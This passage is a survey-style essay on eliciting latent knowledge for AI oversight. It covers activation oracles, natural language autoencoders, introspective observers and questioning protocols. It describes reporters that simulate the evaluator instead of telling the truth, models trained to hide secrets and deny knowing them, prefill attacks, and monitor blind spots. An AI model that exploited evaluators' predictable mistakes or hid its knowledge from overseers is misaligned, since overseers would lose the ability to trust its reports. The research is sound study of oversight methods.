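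In one small simulated environment, Nixon finds that the agent with more memory can distinguish 781 categories and the agent with less can distinguish 289. This gives a bound of 1.43 bits per step.

The formula is hard to apply to oversight, partly because it assumes that every category is equally common. An agent may spend most of its time in a few categories, and the other agent then needs much less information on average. In the same environment, Nixon calculates that the requirement falls from 1.43 bits to 0.29 when the agents act at random, and to 0.08 when they act sensibly. Nixon therefore also describes 1.43 bits as a worst-case upper limit. It is a minimum only when all the categories are about equally common.

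The number of bits actually needed can also be much higher than the formula gives. Nixon ran the simulation for two, three, four and five steps and allowed less error in the longer runs. The smallest message sizes that worked were 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits per step, while the formula gave 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29.

The theorem also assumes that each of the human's categories is made up of whole AI categories, so the bound covers coarse codes but not ontology mismatch. The bound counts every distinction the AI can make, even when the decision depends on only one fact, as it does for the vault's overseers. Nixon lists this as an open problem and notes that the true minimum could be substantially lower.

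Nobody yet knows how to count the categories of a person or of a large network, so the formula can't be applied to any real system. The result might be fairly small, though, because the formula uses logarithms. If an AI could distinguish a million times as many categories as its overseer, the bound would be about 20 bits per step, or half a second of speech. That would be a heavy burden if the AI took thousands of steps an hour and the overseer had to follow each one, but not if the overseer only had to judge a finished plan.

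### Whether networks and people share concepts

How often ontology mismatch occurs in practice depends on whether people and networks tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, believe they largely do. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have found apparent representations of familiar human concepts inside neural networks and have successfully joined parts of different networks. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues also suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

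None of this guarantees that a particular concept will carry over. Two models can make identical predictions and still work completely differently inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's.

Suppose two cameras film the vault, and the overseers and the network make the same predictions about what both will show. Suppose also that the network's internal variables account for everything that connects the two recordings, so that anyone who knew them would learn nothing more about one recording from seeing the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the overseers can read off the value of a concept from each recording alone, the network's variables determine that value too. Anything that each recording reveals on its own is part of what connects them, so the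 network's variables account for it.

If the overseers could read the concept from only one of the recordings, the network's internal variable might not determine the concept. The network might store the other recording as that variable, which would fully account for the connection between the recordings. Concepts that pass the test include the temperature of a gas, which is the same in every part of the container, and the colour of a bicycle, which shows in any small patch of a photograph.

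On ordinary days, "the diamond is on the pedestal" meets the theorem's conditions because each camera shows it. When a thief tapes a photograph over one of the lenses, that camera no longer shows whether the diamond is there. A version of the theorem allows small errors, but it measures them on average. If one in 10,000 recordings that show the diamond is an undetectable fake, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.0015 bits. The conditions can therefore hold almost exactly while the translation fails on the days when tampering occurs. The theorem also requires the network and its overseers to make equal predictions, but overseers worry most about a network that predicts the world better than they do.

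Chess provides evidence that networks can develop concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers isolated concepts in AlphaZero that do not appear in human games and taught them to expert players. The experts could understand these concepts but struggled to learn those that conflicted strongly with accepted ideas about how to play.

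The evidence that networks contain human concepts may also look stronger than it is, because a researcher who searches a network only for human concepts will not find any others. A model's verbal explanations may add to this impression. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that a model explaining itself may replace its internal concepts with the closest human ones, so that its explanation no longer matches its reasoning. The speakers studied by Jäger and colleagues similarly choose the word with the nearest prototype, but their listeners know how large a region each word covers. An overseer who hears "diamond" doesn't know how far the network's concept extends beyond real diamonds.

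Both sides can be right about different cases. Language models learn from text written by people, so their training strongly favors human concepts, while AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger than any human player. Christiano and colleagues suggest that models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. If so, today's networks are weak evidence about the ones overseers will find hardest to check. Agreement on typical examples is also weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones, since two concepts can match on every diamond ever photographed and still differ on a replica.

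The chess study shows that people can extend their own vocabulary. Experts learned something from a network that they had not learned from human games, so overseers might also learn some of a model's categories instead of waiting for a translation. But chess players can test a new idea by playing it and seeing whether they win. The overseers of the vault would have no such test for a new category if the footage looked the same whether or not the diamond was there.

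## Experiments that turn internal states into words

A *verbaliser* is a model that turns another network's activations into text. Even without the network's cooperation, a perfect one would produce the direct report described in the revelation principle.

Researchers often test verbalisers on facts they have planted in a model, for example by training it to keep a secret.

### Activation oracles

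Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a verbaliser meant to answer any question about a model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target) with some extra training. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the target on a text and save its activations at one layer, one vector (a list of numbers) for each token they choose.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle. It gives the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, one for each saved vector, and a question in English, such as whether the text is positive in tone.
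3. After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, they add each saved vector to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

If *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and *v* is the saved vector, the new activation is

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The saved vector keeps its direction but takes on the length of the oracle's own activation, so researchers can mix vectors from different sources without adjusting each one. The oracle therefore never learns how long the saved vector was.

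Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about hidden instructions the target had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the saved ones, which requires no human labels. Training took ten hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

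They then tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets in later training, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. On other models, which followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. It needed one question per test, while the earlier methods used pipelines that people had tuned for each task.

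On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, the best method that used no activations did better than the oracle. It had the model complete a phrase like "The secret is".

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance, and gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after that training. The oracle and an existing tool both averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject without detecting anything wrong with the advice.

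A 21% success rate is impressive for a secret that appears nowhere in the text, but the oracle still fails about four times in five. It usually answers even then, because it was never trained to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues also note that narrow training had changed one or a few behaviours in each model, while ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

### A control that sees only the text

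A verbaliser can also give a right answer without learning anything about the target's knowledge. Since the activations determine the input text, the verbaliser could reconstruct the text and answer from that.

In Li and colleagues' control, a model that saw only the input text did about as well as the better of two verbalisers that predate activation oracles. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model on questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training it for the task. Earlier studies had evaluated both on simple factual questions. For example, the target model reads a text about the United States and the verbaliser has to name the currency.

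Li and colleagues also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then had an ordinary model answer questions from the rebuilt text. The table gives the share of correct answers when all the models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Question | LIT, from activations | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
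| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

LIT did better than the control only on the two questions about athletes. Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, another model of the same size, the control beat LIT by 68% to 61%. These benchmarks can therefore show whether information about the text survives in the activations, but not whether a verbaliser has extracted knowledge stored in the target.

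Li and colleagues then built a test that can't be answered from the text alone. They trained target models on biographies of fictional people and asked verbalisers for details such as a person's country or favourite food. When the details fitted what the names suggested, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT got it right 3% of the time. When they made up both the names and the details, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions, although the target had learned the answers.

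They also trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts and used it to read a target model that had not been trained on them. A verbaliser that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero. LIT gave the made-up answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain some of this, but probably not the 45%.

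Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for openly available models scored about 14%, compared with about 5% without the special training, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The prompts contained only names, so some of the signal must have come from the activations. The target models' answers also depended on the question format. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions asked for a yes or no.

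The control has since changed how researchers build and judge verbalisers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had another model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. With this and other changes, their oracles' score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 on a set of tests where zero is chance.

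On one task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50. With 50 activations, it outscored a model that had the whole text but no activations, which suggests that it got useful information from the internal state. However, after extra training on a set of narrow tasks, the oracle did no better than a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations to answer one fixed question.

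Bauer and colleagues also filtered out bad answers by asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping only the answers that at least eight of the ten agreed on. On the Taboo game, this simple method raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An overseer might accept losing four cases out of five, because a missing answer does less harm than a confident mistake. But the filter doesn't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

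Reconstructing text from activations remains hard to beat. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained to do this outperformed verbalisers matched to the target model when the activations came from larger models.

### When an oracle leaves something out

An overseer who asks whether the activations contain any sign of tampering and is told "no" cannot safely conclude that there is none, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained 20 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to use one of five secret words without revealing it. When the more cooperative copies gave hints, a standard oracle named the word 93% of the time.

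Bersia and Gaintseva found that further training could make an oracle less able to name one word, though it could often still name others. In the clearest comparison, which averaged over several kinds of prompt, the standard oracle named the word 94% of the time and the affected oracles named it 35% of the time. Even when a close associate of the word also counted as a success, the rates were 99% and 51%.

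The information did reach the affected oracles, since linear probes could still detect the word in their activations when they didn't output it. Further analysis traced the loss to the later stages, where the oracle turns what it has read into words. An oracle can therefore contain information that its answers leave out, just like the model it is meant to interpret.

The evidence has limits. The blind spots were smaller and less clear for copies that refused to discuss the secret, because every oracle did worse on those. The probes that read the 20 copies directly were nearly perfect, but they were trained and tested on the same copies, so they may have partly learned to recognise each copy rather than its word. Bersia and Gaintseva tested one small model with planted secrets, so their results don't show how often an oracle in ordinary use has a blind spot.

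### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and researchers can write those only for facts they already understand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their system has two parts, which both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and a *reconstructor* turns *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards both parts for making the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, so researchers don't need to know what the activation means.

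Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction recovers. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. Their systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of the input text, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The researchers could also edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into activations, and shift the model's activations in the direction of the difference. When the model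 planned to rhyme with "rabbit" in a poem, changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description altered the rhyme about half the time.

The descriptions also contain false details. If the text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for repeated themes.

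The reconstructor can't correct such errors if a false description leads it to the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training shows only that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code made of English words, and overseers would then read fluent sentences without knowing what they encoded.

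*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. The system's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes only about ten bits, so a description can pass this test and still omit or misstate most of what an overseer would want to know.

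An auditor may also have to use a verbaliser on a modified copy of the model it was built for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with twelve models that concealed a word. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. An auditor who already knew the word could find it easily, but one who didn't would have to search through many descriptions that don't mention it.

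Variance measures how far activations spread out, and a fact can account for a tiny share of it but still determine what the model does. A description that scores 0.8 therefore doesn't necessarily contain 80% of what matters.

### The part a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that the model itself can report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and began by measuring how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. This gives a matrix of derivatives, which they averaged over 1,000 prompts:

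*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t′*) / ∂*h*(this layer, token *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

A model's last step multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The product *WJ* gives each token a direction in the activations of the earlier layer. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. Averaging separates what the model could output in many situations from what it is about to output in one.

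Gurnee and colleagues then approximated each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. They call this sum the activation's component in the *J-space*, the part that the model can readily put into words. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance. For the activations of particular concepts, a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance lay in the J-space.

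The J-space part of a representation holds a small share of the variance but has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced the internal representation of that item with that of another, such as soccer with rugby. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest, which held about 93% of the variance. The smaller effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

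The J-space also affects reasoning that the model never writes down. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6.

Other processing does not depend on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Information about the correct language was clearly available to whatever part of the network produced the text, but the model's report no longer reflected it.

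Suppose an overseer wanted a list of the 25 active words for one token at one layer. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, specifying those 25 takes about 341 bits, or nine seconds of speech. Reading out a full vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each would take 28 minutes. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the word lists for one layer would take almost two and a half hours, so an overseer would have to choose where to look.

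However, the 25 words don't summarise everything else, and their share of the variance doesn't measure their share of the model's knowledge. The remaining 90% or more of the variance includes grammar and bookkeeping that no overseer would need, but it may also include things an overseer would want to know. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space altogether.

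What the model can report also depends on the question it is asked. When the model had to continue a fixed-width passage, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Changing those numbers changed its answer to 65. The count had already guided the line breaks, and the question made it reportable. This supports premise 5, because a question can bring out information that a fixed readout of the reportable part would miss.

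The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an incomplete approximation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares newer tools that produce whole phrases. These tools still look for concepts that people have words for, so they could all miss a network category that influences the model but matches no human concept.

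### Asking the model about itself

A model's answers about itself might reflect its internal state or just be what such a model would plausibly write. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by telling Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asking what it noticed. When they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question, it named the word in most trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that did most to relay the J-space cut the rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it. The reports therefore depended on the internal state, at least when the researchers had implanted the thought and told the model to look for it.

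Training can improve self-description. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Belinda Li and others, which found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies this idea to oversight by adding an *observer* role to Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, alongside the usual assistant role. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can access the same activations, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and its training rewards only accuracy.

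In the first stage, the observer learned to predict what the assistant would do and to explain what it had just done. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and answers after seeing samples of the assistant's replies. In the second stage, the observer estimated the probability that the assistant would behave a certain way if the prompt were changed. The researchers sampled the assistant's replies to the changed prompt and penalised the observer by the squared difference between its estimate and the actual frequency. For example, if the estimate was 70% and the assistant behaved that way in 40% of samples, the penalty was 0.3², or 0.09.

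An observer minimizes this penalty by reporting its best estimate, so the rule is incentive compatible, like the second-price auction. The rule needs no payments because training provides the incentive.

The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect flattery, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour in conversations unlike its training data. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

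| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| General training in honesty | 0.864 |
| A more capable model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly, without extra training | 0.776 |
| Larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The models in the last row are the privileged-information control. They learned from the same examples but couldn't use the assistant's activations. The difference of more than 0.2 probably overstates what access to the activations adds, because an outside model without this training scored 0.828, about 0.08 below the observer. When every method could reason at length before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and roughly matched the outside model.

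The observer's results also varied across tests. It gained most on flattery and on cases where irrelevant preferences had swayed the model's numerical estimates, but it did slightly worse than the best alternative on lies told under pressure. The test for cheating on programming tasks had only 40 cases.

The training works because researchers can run the assistant again and count what it does. This makes the observer a good source on the assistant's behaviour, including behaviour the assistant would deny. The vault's overseers are asking about the diamond, but running the predictor again would only produce more footage. They could ask an observer whether the predictor would still forecast the same footage if a thief had taped a photograph over the lens, and check the answer by running the predictor on that case, but only if they had already thought of that possibility.

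## Questioning a model and converging on an answer

An overseer who questions a network, whether through a reporter, an activation oracle or an observer, asks for the value of one function of its internal state. A full report of the state *s* is *s* itself, while the answer to a question *q* is *q*(*s*). The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has a yes-or-no answer for every state the predictor could be in, so the answer takes one bit even if the state takes 2.1 billion bits.

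### Twenty answers and a million hypotheses

Suppose the overseers have listed a million things that could have happened in the vault and numbered the entries from 0 to 999,999. Each number can be written with 20 binary digits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The overseers can ask whether the first digit of the correct entry's number is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Twenty honest answers identify the entry. Those answers amount to 20 bits, which speech conveys in about half a second.

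The overseers need fewer answers on average if one entry is much more likely than the rest. Suppose "nothing unusual happened" is correct 99% of the time. If they ask about that entry first and go through the digits only when the answer is "no", they need an average of 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2 answers.

If each of twenty answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all twenty are right only 82% of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 99.4% but requires 60 answers. Repetition doesn't correct a wrong answer that the network has learned, because the network will give the same answer each time.

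The method also requires a list that the overseers can write, that the network understands as they do, and that contains the truth. If a thief uses a trick that nobody listed, the network still has to answer yes or no twenty times, and its answers will give the number of some other entry. The overseers can guard against this by adding an entry for "none of the above", which needs no extra question because twenty digits can number 48,576 more entries than the list contains. If the network picks that entry, the overseers learn only that the list is incomplete and still have to work out what is missing.

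One broad question can avoid the need to list every kind of tampering. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the overseers ask whether the video shows what is happening in the room. An honest "no" covers any tampering, including kinds nobody has imagined. The question doesn't cover harm outside the room, or harm that the camera shows accurately but people fail to recognise. For example, a plan that kept the diamond on its pedestal but sold the vault's access codes would pass.

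### Knowledge that nobody has a question for

Paul Christiano uses the term *inaccessible information* in discussing how to learn from a model about parts of the world that people can't check directly. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem using a hypothetical world where people have machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a network on the planets' positions over a few hundred days, and it then accurately predicts their positions many days ahead.

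People who have never thought of a gravitational force can ask a neural network where Mars will be next month and later check the answer with a telescope. The network may also contain something equivalent to the law of gravitation, but they can't ask about it because they lack the concept. Asking more questions about positions won't help, since those questions use only the concepts they already have.

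The vault's overseers, by contrast, know what to ask, but they can't check the answer after a well-hidden theft. They can rely on it only if a reporter that is honest about checkable facts is also honest about those they can't check.

### Two reporters with the same score

The direct translator and the human simulator show why that may not happen. The translator answers from what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, while the simulator answers only from the planned actions and the footage a person would see.

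In the training cases that Christiano and colleagues describe, a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering with a sensor is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. If overseers label 10,000 such cases and get every one right, both reporters score 10,000. The overseers can't add cases that would separate the two reporters, because they would label those cases wrong.

The translator scores lower than the simulator if people make mistakes in labelling. Suppose they mislabel ten of 10,000 cases because the staging fooled them. The translator gives the true answer each time and scores 9,990, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 10,000. Training would then favour the simulator, and a vault that used the simulator's answers to choose its plans would again tend to pick ones that fool people.

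### Learnable mistakes and perfect feedback

Friedl and colleagues formalize this argument as theorems. In their model, an agent sees part of its environment and answers a question. An evaluator, who may see different things, gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. Because the evaluator could be an automatic procedure, they use the term *evaluation simulator* for an agent that says what the evaluator would conclude. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest expected reward under every change to its environment.

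Friedl and colleagues begin with a result that favours training. Suppose someone rewards a football referee for each decision that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. His best strategy is to call what he believes, even though about one call in a hundred will be wrong. Rewarding true answers therefore encourages honest ones. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information always guesses correctly, so honest answers and true answers are the same.

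Real evaluators make mistakes, some of them predictable. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so a capable agent gives the answer most likely to match, even when it believes a different one.

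One of their examples is an agent that judges whether computer code is correct, with an engineer as evaluator. Suppose the engineer misses a timing bug in 90% of the programs that contain it, and the agent always spots it. Calling such a program correct earns the reward 90% of the time, and calling it faulty only 10%. If the engineer missed the bug only 40% of the time, calling the program faulty would earn the reward 60% of the time, so the honest answer would be the agent's best choice.

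So when the agent is sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, the evaluator's mistakes do harm only if the evaluator is wrong more often than right on some group of cases that the agent can recognise. But an engineer who is right 99% of the time overall could easily be wrong on most cases in such a group.

Friedl and colleagues then suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An agent trying to tell the truth and an agent trying to match the evaluator would behave the same throughout training but differently afterwards. They prove that a training strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator.

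The theorem assumes that the training strategy is "indifferent" between an honest and a dishonest agent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either. Given this assumption, it is unsurprising that training may produce the dishonest one. The theorem shows that even perfect feedback does not remove this possibility. It gives no probability, so the risk could be 1% or 99%. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. That follows only if nothing else in the training process favours honesty.

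The theorem on learnable mistakes requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. This condition fits a training exercise but not a vault where the answer decides whether a plan goes ahead. The theorem also requires the agent to be optimal under every possible change to its environment, and no existing network is. Neither theorem addresses ontology mismatch or causal questions.

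### Making training prefer the honest reporter

If indifference is the problem, developers could try to make training favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do this and look for a case where each would fail.

One way to check a reporter is to compare its answers across many inputs. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the camera shows the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks like a human simulator. An honest reporter's answers will be consistent because they are true, but a dishonest one has to prepare a consistent story. If the overseers compare ten cases drawn at random from 1,000 variations, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, far too many to prepare a story for each.

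Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that a reporter can always cheat, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. A dishonest reporter only has to satisfy the checks that people can apply, and the effort this takes depends mainly on how people reason. An honest reporter has to translate what the predictor knows, which takes more effort as the predictor gets more complex. For a complicated enough predictor, faking consistency could therefore be easier than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from watertight and think some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

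Developers could also look inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as a subject for future work. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter according to how much computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. The predicted footage comes last in that computation, so a reporter that depends on it gets the highest penalty. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft will happen, but the simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether anyone will notice the rip.

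However, a more careful thief could reverse the advantage. Suppose the thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to detect the theft. At the moment of tampering, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can tell what people will believe would say "safe" before an honest one could answer.

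Developers might instead favour reporters that answer quickly, because a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the footage, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But for a large enough predictor, translating is again slower. Developers would therefore need training questions that are very hard to answer by human reasoning but easy to answer by translation. Not every hard question qualifies, since an encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more hopeful than their earlier ones because they could not rule out that a cleverly designed set of questions would work.

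A translator also works with only one predictor. It might rely, for example, on whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, so its answers would become nonsense if someone rearranged those variables. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with many predictors, and developers could penalise reporters for this. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. This adds little to its size if the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation of billions of atoms that all follow the same few laws would be.

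Each of these worst-case counterexamples describes a network for which a method could fail, but none shows that ordinary networks are like that. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that people who are generally optimistic about AI safety may expect training on easy questions to produce honest answers to hard ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether that expectation is right.

### Models with planted secrets

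To score an experiment of this kind, researchers must know what knowledge the network has, so they often plant it themselves. An early study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), used models that sometimes gave wrong answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when the outputs were wrong. This is evidence that a network can represent the truth separately from its outputs. But such probes learn from labelled examples, so overseers would still need to know whether a probe trained on easy cases could be trusted on hard ones.

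*Split Personality Training* trains an alternate personality within the model itself, rather than a separate decoder to read the activations. The alternate personality can draw on the model's internal states when it reports. The observer trained to answer questions about an assistant is based on a similar idea.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo with a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They tried to find the word by questioning the model and by reading its internal states. To read the internal states, they used the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation into scores for possible output tokens, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into a few learned features. Questioning the model and reading its internal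 states were both effective, but the researchers consider the experiment a proof of concept and recommend tests on more complex models.

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested which techniques best helped another language model, acting as auditor, guess the secret.

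*Prefill attacks*, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model finish it, worked best in all three settings. They do not use the model's internal states. Models that denied the secret when asked directly revealed it when completing a half-finished sentence, so the wording of a question matters as well as the fact it asks for. An auditor could also avoid mentioning the secret. If a model's clothing recommendations changed with the user's gender, a few requests for recommendations might be enough to reveal the gender it had inferred.

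These models were trained to deny a fact in response to certain questions, and a prefill attack gets around the denial. A human simulator has instead learned to give the answer its evaluator would believe, and it might well complete a prefilled sentence with that answer too. Success at recovering a planted secret is therefore good evidence about models that withhold information, but weaker evidence about the failure Friedl and colleagues describe.

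*MechELK* (2026) reports a score for cases in which a model answers wrongly or evasively. Its method has three steps:

1. It locates the activations that seem to hold the relevant knowledge. For this it uses sparse autoencoders and *activation patching*, which replaces activations from one run with those from another to see whether the answer changes.
2. It tests whether those activations cause the model's behaviour or are only correlated with the right answer.
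3. It adjusts the activations so that the knowledge appears in the output, without changing the weights.

The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of these cases. This is a high figure, since a model may also answer wrongly because it doesn't know the right answer. To interpret it, we would need to know how often the method finds "knowledge" of facts that a model never learned. The verbalisers that Li and colleagues tested sometimes made this error, naming facts that only the verbaliser had been taught.

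### Trading estimates instead of evidence

So far the overseers have asked questions and the model has answered. In an *agreement protocol*, both announce estimates of the same quantity, such as the probability that the diamond is gone, and revise them after hearing each other's. They share only the estimates, not the evidence behind them.

Suppose nine situations are equally likely, and the diamond is gone only in situations 3 and 4. The overseers' evidence tells them whether the situation is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The model's evidence tells it whether the situation is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or is number 9. Each side knows how the other's evidence works. The real situation is number 1, and the exchange goes as follows:

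1. The overseers know the situation is in 1–3, so they announce a probability of 1/3.
2. The model knows it is in 1–4, so it announces 1/2.
3. The overseers learn nothing new from this and announce 1/3 again.
4. The model reasons that if the overseers' group had been 4–6, its announcement of 1/2 would have told them that the situation was number 4, and they would now be certain that the diamond was gone. Their group must therefore be 1–3, so the model also announces 1/3.

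Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from the same prior (the same probabilities before either sees any evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge. Their estimates must then be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on.

The proof takes the smallest set of situations that is common knowledge between the overseers and the model. Within this set, the overseers' estimate is *a* whatever their own evidence, so the event's probability over the whole set, which is an average of these estimates, is also *a*. By the same reasoning, this probability equals the model's estimate *b*, so *a* = *b*.

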